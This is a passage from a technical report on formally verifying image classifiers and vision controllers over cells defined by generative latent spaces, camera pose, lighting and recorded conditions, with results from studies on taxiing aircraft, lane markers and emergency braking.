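If the decoder leaves out some variation, the network can look insensitive to that variation simply because it wasn't tested on it. Suppose the brightness of stickers on stop signs is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the classifier fails whenever the sticker is brighter than 0.8. If the decoder draws every sticker at 0.5, the verifier can prove the cell safe even though the classifier fails on 20% of stickered signs in use. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, a latent cell can miss such variation because the encoder maps all versions of an attribute to the same latent point, or because the decoder can't draw the differences.

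Average reconstruction error is a poor test for this because important details can be small. A distant sign of 10 by 10 pixels fills 0.15% of a 256 by 256 image. If the decoder gets every value in the sign wrong by 0.5 and everything else right, the root-mean-square error over the image is only 0.02.

A better test uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The tester encodes and decodes both images, shuffles the results, and has people or a trained detector classify them by that attribute. If they do no better than chance, the cell doesn't test that attribute. Hanspal and Lomuscio used a detector this way to check whether decoded images showed the intended transformation. It detected the transformation less often in latent spaces with more dimensions.

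A model that produces a single image for each state of the vehicle or machine leaves out variation by design, because the same state can look different as the environment changes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* criticises an earlier model for this and adds latent variables to its own to represent the variation. Verification with the new model settled over 80% of the state space on the colour version of a benchmark.

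### Fine pixel changes

Decoders also tend to remove sensor noise, because a decoder with d latent numbers can change the image in at most d independent directions near any latent point. Independent noise spreads its squared size evenly over all n pixel values, so on average the decoder can reproduce at most d/n of that squared size. The underwater robot's model has eight latent numbers and 196,608 pixel values, which puts the limit at about 0.004%.

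More latent dimensions don't necessarily solve the problem. Wong and Kolter trained a model on MNIST digits with L-infinity noise of up to 0.3, using 784 latent numbers, one for each pixel. The closest image they could find in the learned set still had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for a model of rotations, shifts and changes of size. The two models had different designs and image sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that a generative model learns regular changes more easily than random ones.

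An assessor can check whether a latent cell includes sensor noise by photographing a still scene many times, then encoding and decoding every photograph. If the photographs vary but their reconstructions hardly do, the cell contains almost no sensor noise, and the assessor has to test noise separately with pixel distance.

### Invalid images and changed labels

A latent cell can contain pictures that show nothing recognisable or an object of another class. Riccio and Tonella measured how often such pictures are produced by five test generators, which are programs that alter an image until a classifier gets it wrong. Each program produced 100 images from the digit 5 in each of two digit collections, MNIST and SVHN. Four of them also produced 20 images each from ImageNet photographs of pizza.

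In the study, 220 people labelled images, two to an image. They could choose a class or say that the image didn't belong to the collection. The table compares the two programs that use generative models with DLFuzz, which slightly changes pixels. Of the two, Sinvad adds random numbers to a latent point, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generator's first layers. The percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

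| Collection | Program | Valid images | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% |

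The two people agreed about 74 of Sinvad's house-number images. They judged 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5, so the classifier was wrong on about six of the 74. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

The programs kept only images that the classifier got "wrong", so these figures do not mean that 91% of a typical latent cell has the wrong label. Suppose that 1% of the images in a cell have changed class and the classifier gives them their new, correct label, while it misclassifies one in a thousand of the rest. An assessor who expects the original label on every image will record a failure rate of about 0.011, and 91% of the recorded failures will be label changes. The more accurate the classifier is, the more a small number of label changes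 distorts the estimate.

People can remove these false alarms by checking every recorded failure. That check misses cases where an image has changed class but the classifier still gives it the old label, because the assessor records that answer as correct. People therefore also need to label a random sample of all the images in the cell. If 300 random images are all still in their original class, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cell's images have changed class.

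Automatic validators cannot yet replace this work. Riccio and Tonella tested SelfOracle and a similar tool, which both use a VAE's reconstruction error. The tools' verdicts matched people's on 78% of images overall. On ImageNet, both tools accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people agreed were not real objects. On MNIST, they rejected many readable digits because the background was not completely black. Neither tool checks whether the label has changed.

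### Diffusion models and other newer generators

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Its images are usually sharper than a VAE's, so it might produce fewer invalid ones. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues tested this with 364 human assessors in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They ran the same search for misclassified images with VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public diffusion model they adapted to each image collection.

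The table shows the share of misclassified images that human assessors judged both valid and still in the original class. The results are for the larger of two starting step sizes. Images whose validity the assessors disagreed on count against the generator.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% (36 of 99) | 44% (42 of 96) | 14% (12 of 87) |
| SVHN | 12% (8 of 66) | 18% (15 of 83) | 4% (4 of 95) |
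| CIFAR-10 | 10% (4 of 39) | 7% (5 of 69) | 43% (37 of 87) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64% (9 of 14) | 27% (23 of 85) | 53% (46 of 87) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60% (15 of 25) | 44% (44 of 99) | 86% (63 of 73) |

The diffusion model was clearly better on CIFAR-10 and pizza, and worst on both digit datasets. The VAE's good percentages on ImageNet are based on very few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting pictures of teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas. Even with a realistic generator, an assessor therefore still needs people to check the kind of images being assessed.

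Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all the models that larger steps make images less likely to be valid or to keep their label. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, the larger step reduced the share of valid images from 39% to 23%, and the share of valid images that kept their label from 58% to 18%. An assessor should repeat the check whenever the cell size changes.

Diffusion models are also slow. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion took 1.9 seconds per image and the VAE took 2.5 milliseconds, so drawing 10,000 images from one cell would take over five hours with Stable Diffusion and 25 seconds with the VAE. Formal verification is harder still, because Stable Diffusion's latent space has 16,384 dimensions and the verifier has to follow every denoising step. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verified small diffusion models that produced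 planned paths instead of images. It required short paths, few denoising steps and randomness only at the start, and verification took considerably longer than with a GAN.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on controlling which parts of the latent space a test generator may sample. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studied truncation, which keeps latent points closer to the average, in the GAN StyleGAN. The settings that best balanced valid images, varied images and failures found included moderate truncation. Unusual images outside the truncated region may still occur in use, so a reliability estimate should count their probability as uncovered.

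*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) limits movement in latent space and measures how similar each new image is to its starting image in a network's internal representation. This can screen out poor images with little computation, but this similarity doesn't establish that the label is unchanged. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) notes that adding noise to latent points gives little control over what changes in the picture, even with a diffusion model. A cell made from such noise is therefore hard to describe in words.

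### Equal latent cells can be unequal in images

A decoder may stretch one part of the latent space and compress another. Let G be the decoder and J its Jacobian at a latent point z, which is the table of rates at which each pixel value changes with each latent number. For a small latent step Δ, the squared L2 distance between the two decoded images is approximately

‖G(z + Δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ

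The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches steps in different directions. Suppose there are two latent numbers and the singular values are 0.1 and 10. A square latent cell of side 0.1, lined up with those directions, then becomes a strip of images 0.01 wide and 1 long. The images at the two ends of the strip could show different classes, while a step across its width would be invisible.

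*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) uses this formula to correct latent distances. It defines the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path between them, where length is measured by how much the generated images change along the path. The correction also makes distances larger where the generator is uncertain, so the shortest paths tend to stay near real data. Ordinary VAEs estimate that uncertainty badly in regions without data, so the method replaces that part of the model.

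They then grouped MNIST digits by distance, without using the labels, and scored how well the groups matched the true digits.

| Digits | Score with straight-line latent distance | Score with corrected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Ordinary latent distance can therefore put images of different classes together even when the model itself separates them fairly well.

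*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers, so straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths. This supports using segments, but a box with equal sides can still let the output change much more in some latent directions than in others. A linear decoder has no curvature, but if its singular values are 0.1 and 10, a latent step in one direction changes the output 100 times as much as an equal step in another.

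Distortion makes the latent radius a poor guide to how much variation a cell contains, but the sum for pmi still holds, as it does for any partition. To measure the distortion, an assessor can compute the singular values at several points in each cell, or decode the two ends of each side and measure the distance between the images. The change in overall volume is not enough to detect distortion, because stretching in one direction can cancel shrinking in another. In the example, 0.1 times 10 is 1, the same as with no distortion. If a cell covers too much image distance in one direction, the assessor can split it in that direction.

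### Latent axes and nameable factors

It is tempting to read a latent coordinate as "lighting" or "pose", but images alone can't determine which coordinates a model should use. Suppose z1 controls lighting and z2 controls pose, and both follow independent standard normal distributions. Define two new coordinates:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

The coordinates u1 and u2 also follow independent standard normal distributions. A second decoder can convert them back to z1 and z2 and then draw the same picture. Both models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish between them, even though changing either coordinate in the second model changes both lighting and pose.

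*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor, such as lighting, affects only its own part. For any model whose latent coordinates are independent, there are infinitely many equivalent models that mix all the coordinates. Learning a disentangled representation without labels therefore depends on assumptions built into the model and the data.

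To test whether such assumptions might still work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and training strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also took settings that had scored well on one data set and used them on another. When they used the same score on both data sets, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in only 59.3% of trials. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

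Labels change this because they can be used both to train the coordinates and to check them. Hanspal and Lomuscio take an image with a known attribute and divide the highest value among the labelled coordinates for other attributes by the value of the coordinate for the known one. The ratio was low after training with labels and close to 1 without them. Classifiers were provably stable over almost the whole range of many labelled coordinates, but only over much smaller ranges of the others. Some of those other coordinates changed the object's class.

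Supervision helps only with the factors that someone has labelled. Disentanglement scores also need careful interpretation, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the study, reports that different measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. Testing the specific claim is safer. For a cell that is supposed to vary only the lighting, this means decoding images from it and checking that pose and everything else stay the same. A partition with unnamed cells can still support an estimate of pmi, but nobody can tell from it which real conditions cause the failures.

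### Learning from failed and successful proofs

When a proof over a latent cell fails, the assessor can inspect the decoded counterexample, as Wu and colleagues suggest. If the image is realistic and a person gives it the original label, the classifier is at fault. If the image is a smear or shows another object, the generator or the choice of cell is at fault.

A proof can succeed because the classifier handles the variation well or because the decoder never produced it, and a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. Looking at random images from the cell helps people spot invalid pictures, but they can easily overlook something that is missing from all of them.

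One way to test a successful proof is to plant a fault in a copy of the classifier. The tester trains the copy to give a wrong answer whenever, say, headlight glare crosses the sign, confirms on real photographs that it does, and then verifies it on the same cell. If the proof still succeeds, the decoder produced no glare that triggers the fault, so the original proof is no evidence about glare.

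The most direct test is to run the classifier on labelled operational photographs whose latent points fall in the verified cells, instead of on their reconstructions. A single error shows that the certificate does not hold for every real image in those cells. If the classifier is right on all of 300 independent images, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on real images from those cells is below 1%. This is much weaker than the certificate's failure rate of zero, but it accounts for the noise and detail that the decoder leaves out.

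## Defining cells by camera pose, lighting and other physical factors

Most latent coordinates have no unit or name, but an assessor can instead describe a cell with quantities that instruments measure, such as "camera turned between 0 and 1 degree to the left, lamp at 80% to 100% of full power". These two ranges describe every image in the cell, and the assessor can estimate the cell's probability from recorded camera positions and light readings.

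The verifier still needs the pixel values that each setting produces. They can come from a formula or from a renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene from a chosen viewpoint. The most general option is a generative model that takes the physical quantities as inputs.

### Why one degree of rotation is hard to verify

In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a point 115 pixels from the centre moves by about two pixels when the picture turns by one degree. Suppose a white dot on a black background starts exactly on pixel A, reaches the neighbouring pixel B after half a degree, and has left B by the end. Image software usually blends neighbouring pixels when a point falls between them, so at an angle of θ degrees the two brightness values are

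A = max(0, 1 − 2θ)

B = 1 − |2θ − 1|

As θ goes from 0 to 1, the pair (A, B) moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0). The rotation can only produce pairs on this bent line. The smallest box around the line is the whole square of side 1, which also contains (1, 1), a picture with two white dots.

Suppose the network wrongly reports two dots whenever A + B is above 1.2. The true sum never exceeds 1, but a verifier can prove this only if its description of the images is tight enough.

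| Description of the images | Upper bound on A + B |
|---|---|
| One interval for each pixel | 2 |
| One straight line above each pixel's curve | 1.5 |
| The same, after splitting the range at half a degree | 1 |

The lines in the second row are A ≤ 1 − θ and B ≤ 0.5 + θ. No other pair of lines gives a smaller upper bound, because at half a degree the line for A must be at 0.5 or higher and the line for B at 1 or higher. After the split, straight lines fit both curves exactly. In a real photograph, thousands of pixels follow different curves, so one degree may need many splits.

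Testing a long list of angles doesn't prove that a network is right at every angle. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a search through a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A network that is right at 30 degrees and at the next angle on the list, 30.00009, could still be wrong between them. Shifts by whole pixels are easier to check because there are only finitely many. If a picture can move by up to three pixels in each direction, running the network on all 49 versions shows whether it is right for every shift.

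### Formulas for light and rotation

Changes of light are the easiest to write down. If b is a change in brightness and c a change in contrast, a pixel value x becomes

x′ = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1)

If y = (1 + c)·x + b, then clipping y to between 0 and 1 gives ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1). Semantify-NN, the tool behind the lightness results above, uses this to write the brightness and contrast change as an extra layer in front of the network. The photograph's pixel values are fixed numbers in that layer and only b and c are inputs, so an ordinary verifier can check a box of brightness and contrast values. Mohapatra and colleagues give similar formulas for hue and saturation.

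Rotation takes more work because each pixel of the turned picture copies its value from a position in the original that changes with the angle. DeepG, the geometric method that GCert improved on, encloses the curve of each pixel's value against the angle between two straight lines. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds on DeepG with a three-step procedure for each pixel.

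1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles.
2. Fit lines that stay below all the samples but as close to them as possible, and do the same from above.
3. Find out how far the curve could cross each line between samples, using a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change. Move the line by that amount.

In the two-pixel example, brightness changes by at most 2 per degree. If the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and all lie below a horizontal line, the curve can rise above that line by at most 0.1. Subdividing the range lowers this limit.

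DeepG uses one line on each side of the curve, and Batten and colleagues use several. Two lines, 2θ and 2 − 2θ, describe the upper limit of pixel B exactly. The upper limit of pixel A doesn't improve, because the allowed values must still form a convex set, so the example would still need a split. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the extra lines resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

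Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) extends randomised smoothing from pixel noise to random transformations, such as brightness changes. Its certificates are probabilistic and apply only to the smoothed classifier.

### Formulas for a moving camera

When a camera turns sideways, objects at the edge of the frame move further across the picture than objects in the middle, so the effect differs from rotating a flat picture. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the method of Batten and colleagues to such camera movements.

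A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. For two positions of the same camera it is

H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹

K describes the lens, R is the camera's rotation and t is its shift. The surface lies at distance d and faces in direction n. Because the formula divides the shift by the distance, shifting the camera 10 cm when a sign is 10 metres away has the same effect as shifting it one metre when the sign is 100 metres away. An assessor who defines cells by camera shift therefore also has to state the distance.

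For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, with horizontal positions measured from the centre of the picture, the pixel at position u copies its value from

u₀ = f · (f·sin ψ + u·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − u·sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, turning the camera one degree moves the center of the image by 8.7 pixels and a point 250 pixels from the center by 11.0 pixels. So even a one-degree turn is a large change for a network that takes pixels as input.

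Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections, allowing each rotation to range from 0 to 5 degrees.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified for roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Verified for pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Verified for yaw (turning sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
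| Average time to bound the pixels | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time to verify | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |

For shifts of up to one metre, the verified share ranged from 50% to 73% on MNIST and from 21% to 83% on CIFAR-10, and was again zero for the signs. Distances in metres have little meaning for handwritten digits, which were not photographed from a known distance. The team chose the focal lengths to make the angular changes reasonable.

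The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign problems. In the others, it searched the whole region between the pixel bounds, which includes pictures that no camera movement produces, so a counterexample there may not be a real failure. However, Durand and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of network failed under simpler pixel changes.

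Smaller ranges are much easier to verify. On MNIST, the verified share for yaw was 76% at one degree, 25% at five and zero at ten. Durand and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a wide range into narrow intervals, which an assessor can use directly as cells.

They also tested a more realistic network, which tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. Pilots would use its answer as advice on whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of one degree. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness.

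### Bounding every view of a scene

A formula that starts from a photograph can be used to certify only variations of that photograph, while a renderer can also draw the scene from places where nobody took a picture. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute the darkest and brightest values each pixel can take over a continuous range of camera poses (positions and directions).

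Li and colleagues' scenes consist of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs of a place. To draw a pixel, the renderer projects every blob onto the picture, calculates how strongly each one covers the pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. Li and colleagues use linear bounds to track ranges of values through these steps.

Li and colleagues needed a new method to bound the result of blending. If the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs could be in front. A simple bound counts all of them at full strength, so the pixel may appear to turn white. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs to determine which hides which. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, compared with a highest sampled value of 0.574.

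The bounds for full scenes are looser. Li and colleagues measure looseness by the average distance between a pixel's darkest and brightest possible colours, which is 1.73 if the pixel could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Picture size | Camera change | Time | Average gap, computed | Average gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 80 × 80 | 10 cm shift | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
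| Toy bulldozer | 80 × 80 | 5.7° rotation | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Airport, 878,000 blobs | 160 × 160 | 0.06° rotation | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Sampling can miss extreme values, so the true gap lies somewhere between the last two columns. Dividing the camera range more finely reduces the gap but takes longer. For a scene with pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

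Li and colleagues did not verify a network on these pictures. That would be difficult because separate bounds for each pixel allow impossible pictures like the one with two white dots. They list better tracking of the relations between pixels as future work.

The same method can vary the scene itself. One test moved the trees by up to a metre, and others changed their colour or opacity. An assessor could use the method to define cells for moving objects or faded paint.

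### Finding the cell from the image

To estimate how often each cell occurs, an assessor has to assign recorded images to cells. If nobody recorded the camera's pose, the assessor may be able to work it out from the image. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) describes a method for calculating a set of poses that is certain to contain the true one, provided that the method's assumptions about the camera and target hold. The method uses geometry rather than a trained network.

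1. Divide the possible poses, each described by three position coordinates and three angles, into boxes.
2. For each box, compute every pixel that a known target, such as a road sign, could cover from any pose in the box. This happens in advance.
3. When an image arrives, discard each box that could not have produced it.
4. In the remaining boxes, use the positions of the target's corners to rule out further poses.

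They tested the method on 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign, taken with an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well. A motion-capture system recorded the true poses. On the raw images, step 3 reduced the 666 starting boxes to an average of 89, and step 4 narrowed the result to 5.5% of the original volume. Each image took 3.4 seconds. After simple noise removal, these figures fell to 49 boxes, 1.2% and 2.1 seconds.

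The true pose was in the calculated set for all 138 images. If the images were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the method misses fewer than about 2.2% of poses in similar conditions. The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible and that noise never erases its edges or changes more than 1% of the pixels. The researchers chose the 1% limit from experience with the camera, so an assessor should measure the noise in the conditions of use.

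If an image could belong to several cells, counting it once in each would give probabilities that add up to more than 1. The assessor can instead merge cells that often can't be told apart from an image, or calculate the lowest and highest probability each cell could have.

### The taxiing aircraft

Formulas and renderers need an explicit description of the scene, but a generative model can learn from examples how physical quantities relate to pictures. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model to check a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using pictures from a camera on its wing.

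The generator has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the runway. The other two are latent variables for differences between pictures taken at the same distance and heading error, such as whether a painted dash is in view. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight simulator pictures covering 200 metres of one runway.

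Katz and colleagues connected the generator to the steering network and divided the states into a 128 by 128 grid, or 16,384 cells. If the grid spans the full range of the training pictures, each cell is about 17 cm wide and covers about half a degree of heading.

1. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle that the network can command for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values.
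2. The equations of motion turn this range into a list of cells that the aircraft could reach next.
3. A cell is safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft provably reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. At larger heading errors, the proof fails for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, probably because there is too little time to turn.

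This result covers a whole trip, so a poor estimate from one picture doesn't count as a failure if the aircraft stays on the runway. In the sum for pmi, each cell's failure rate becomes the probability that an aircraft starting in that cell leaves the runway, and the operational profile describes where trips start.

Katz and colleagues had to simplify the system. The steering network reads greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that these come from colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels. They also replaced their first generator with a smaller one that imitates it and has four hidden layers of 256 units.

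The proof is also limited to values between −0.8 and 0.8 for both latent variables. They were spread evenly between −1 and 1 during training, but the generator produced faulty pictures near the ends. Both variables fall in the narrower range for 64% of the generator's latent distribution. Katz and colleagues found that excluding the other 36% hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training pictures, which suggests that it added little real variety.

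### Lane markers and emergency braking

Other projects have used the same design for road vehicles. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) checked a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker. Their generator draws 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white pictures from the true distance and the vehicle's angle to the marker. They required the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance everywhere in a cell. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can tell where the vehicle was without looking at the picture.

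In a second experiment, a latent variable controlled the width of a gap in the painted line. The verifier proved that the error stayed within the permitted limit in a smaller share of cells, even though the team had doubled that limit to 0.5 metres. The estimating network and the range of distances also differed, so the gap may not explain the whole drop.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* studies a car that has to stop before an obstacle. It divides distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. In the paper's own generator, each latent variable stands for a physical condition such as lighting, so a box of latent values corresponds to a known range of conditions.

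| Task | Parameters in the generator | Cells | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane marker | about 4,400 | 400 | 54.5% | 14.0% | 31.5% | 208 hours |
| Lane marker with gaps | about 4,400 | 242 | 36.8% | 36.4% | 26.9% | not stated |
| Braking, grey pictures, earlier verifier | 430,000 | 10,000 | 26.7% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 374 GPU-hours |
| Braking, grey pictures, 2026 verifier | 430,000 | 10,000 | 65.4% | 34.6% | 0% | 1,043 GPU-hours |
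| Braking, colour pictures, 2026 verifier | 29,000 | 10,000 | 46.8% | 35.0% | 18.3% | 550 GPU-hours |

The two braking results for grey pictures use the same generator, so the improvement comes from the verifier and the extra computing time. The 2026 verifier proved 6,536 of these cells. For 3,774 of them, including all 2,669 that the earlier verifier had proved, it worked backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it. In the colour version, the verifier had so far analysed almost none of the undecided cells, and the paper estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

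Many of the braking failures occur because the car cannot stop in time, regardless of the camera. At the strongest deceleration in the benchmark, 7.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could prevent a collision when the car starts in nearly a third of the grid. One counterexample also marks a whole cell as unsafe, so the 35% of cells with counterexamples is a poor estimate of how often the system would fail.

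The choice of vision network also affects these figures. For colour pictures, the researchers replaced the benchmark's attention network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. In comparable runs of about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the original had a smaller average distance error, 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network.

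### Generators in the verification competition

Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition use generators with physical inputs. In their competition report, Ladner and colleagues describe both.

The cGAN benchmark is named after the conditional GAN, which receives chosen quantities as well as noise. Its generator draws the view from a car behind another vehicle, using five inputs, one for the distance to that vehicle and four for the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to estimate the distance, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. The pictures are 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the joined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, far more than the taxiing system.

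The second network is the discriminator trained alongside the generator to tell real pictures from generated ones. A proof shows only that the two networks' distance estimates agree. The picture could still look wrong to a person, since both networks could have learned the same mistake.

LinearizeNN uses the taxiing system, with four inputs and 203,000 parameters. In each small region of states, the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of a linear formula. Engineers can then analyse the aircraft's motion with the formulas instead of the network, as long as they allow for the margin.

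Both benchmarks belong to the main track, which α,β-CROWN won. Its score there is relative to the other tools, so it doesn't show what share of these instances the tool proved.

### Testing the model against photographs

All these proofs assume that the formula, scene or generator produces the right pictures. *Stochastic World Models* states that no formal guarantee connects its generator to a real camera. Its training and test pictures come from a simulator, as do those used by Katz and colleagues and by Serrano and colleagues. An assessor therefore has to check how well the generator imitates the simulator and how well the simulator imitates the camera, and can test both at once with photographs taken at measured settings.

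One way to test a formula for camera movement is to photograph a scene, move the camera by a measured amount, photograph the scene again, and compare the second photograph with the formula's output for the first. This reveals lens distortion and objects that stand out from the flat surface. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a sideways shift of 10 cm moves a sign 10 metres away by five pixels, but a post 5 metres away by ten. A formula that treats the whole picture as one flat surface at the sign's distance therefore puts the post five pixels from its true position. Pure rotation doesn't cause this error, because the surface's distance and direction drop out of the formula when the camera's translation t is zero.

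When a camera turns, new parts of the scene come into view at the edge of the picture, and a formula that simulates the turn has to fill them with made-up pixels. When Durand and colleagues filled these areas with black, they verified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for yaw up to 2.5 degrees. Repeating the pixels at the edge raised this to 42%. An assessor can avoid the problem by applying the formula to a wider photograph and then cropping it.

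An assessor can check the model of a rendered scene by taking new photographs from known poses and counting the pixels that fall outside the computed bounds. A high count shows that the scene model is wrong. A low count is informative only if the bounds are tight, since almost any photograph fits between bounds that run from black to white. The assessor should repeat the test after any change to the scene model. Li and colleagues made such a change when they rebuilt the bulldozer scene without long, thin blobs, which had made the bounds much looser.

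To test a generator, Katz and colleagues take each training picture and search for the closest picture the generator can draw in the same state. The distances revealed that one candidate had learned to draw the runway only between the painted dashes. New pictures would be a stronger test than training pictures. *Stochastic World Models* used new simulator pictures and found that a generator's size did not predict its quality. For colour pictures of the braking scene, its generator with 29,000 parameters had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.191 for an older one with 3.9 million.

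As with decoded images, the assessor should run the network on the photograph and the matching generated picture. Suppose a proof shows that the network's distance estimate is within 0.25 metres of the truth on every generated picture in a cell. If the estimates on real photographs never differ by more than 0.1 metres from those on the matching generated pictures, the error on the photographs is at most 0.35 metres. The assessor doesn't need the proof to check those photographs, because the estimates can be compared directly with the measured distances. The proof adds information about settings that nobody photographed, if the 0.1-metre limit holds there too.

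### Factors missing from the list

A physical description covers only the factors someone chose to include. The others stay fixed, or the generator's latent variables capture them without labeling them. In the taxiing system, position along the runway affects the image through the latent variables. The system has no inputs for weather or time of day, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

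Checking factors one at a time also misses their combinations. Suppose the correct label scores 1.0 points above the next-highest label, and turning the camera five degrees and dimming the light each reduce this margin by 0.6. The network passes each test with a margin of 0.4, but if the reductions add, it fails by 0.2 when both changes occur together. To cover such cases, a cell needs a range for both factors. Dividing each factor into ten intervals gives a million cells for the six pose coordinates, and ten million when light is added.

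An assessor can look for missing factors by holding the listed ones fixed. For the taxiing system, the assessor could park the aircraft at a marked position and heading, then photograph the runway on different days and at different hours. If the network's output varies more across these photographs than across the generator's full latent range for that state, something outside the list is affecting it. The photographs may show the missing factor, such as a shadow, a wet surface or fresh tyre marks.

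The assessor can then add the factor to the model or count the affected conditions as uncovered. If the runway is wet on 15% of trips and the generator was trained only on images of it dry, 0.15 belongs in the uncovered probability, even if the verifier has proved all 16,384 cells.

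## Defining cells by recorded conditions and named attributes

An assessor can define a cell by a recorded condition, such as a runway being wet when it was photographed, even though nobody has a formula for every way a wet runway can look. People or instruments can decide whether an image belongs to "wet road at dusk" or "partly hidden pedestrian". But such cells give a verifier no range of values to check, so the assessor has to estimate the failure rate by sampling.

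### Building a table of conditions

For a pedestrian detector, the procedure could look like this.

1. List the factors that vary in the intended conditions of use, and the values each can take. Examples are road surface (dry, wet, snowy), light (day, dusk, night) and pedestrian (none, fully visible, partly hidden). These values give 27 cells. Adding "other" to a factor provides a cell for images that the list did not foresee.
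2. Write a rule for each value. "Dusk" could mean that the sun is up to six degrees below the horizon, and "partly hidden" that something covers between 20% and 80% of the person's outline.
3. Label a random sample of operational images by cell. Each cell's share of the sample estimates its probability.
4. Draw images at random from each cell and compare the network's answers with the correct ones. The assessor can collect extra images for rare cells, because the cell probabilities restore the right proportions in the sum for pmi.
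5. Merge cells that have too few images, and split cells in which errors concentrate.

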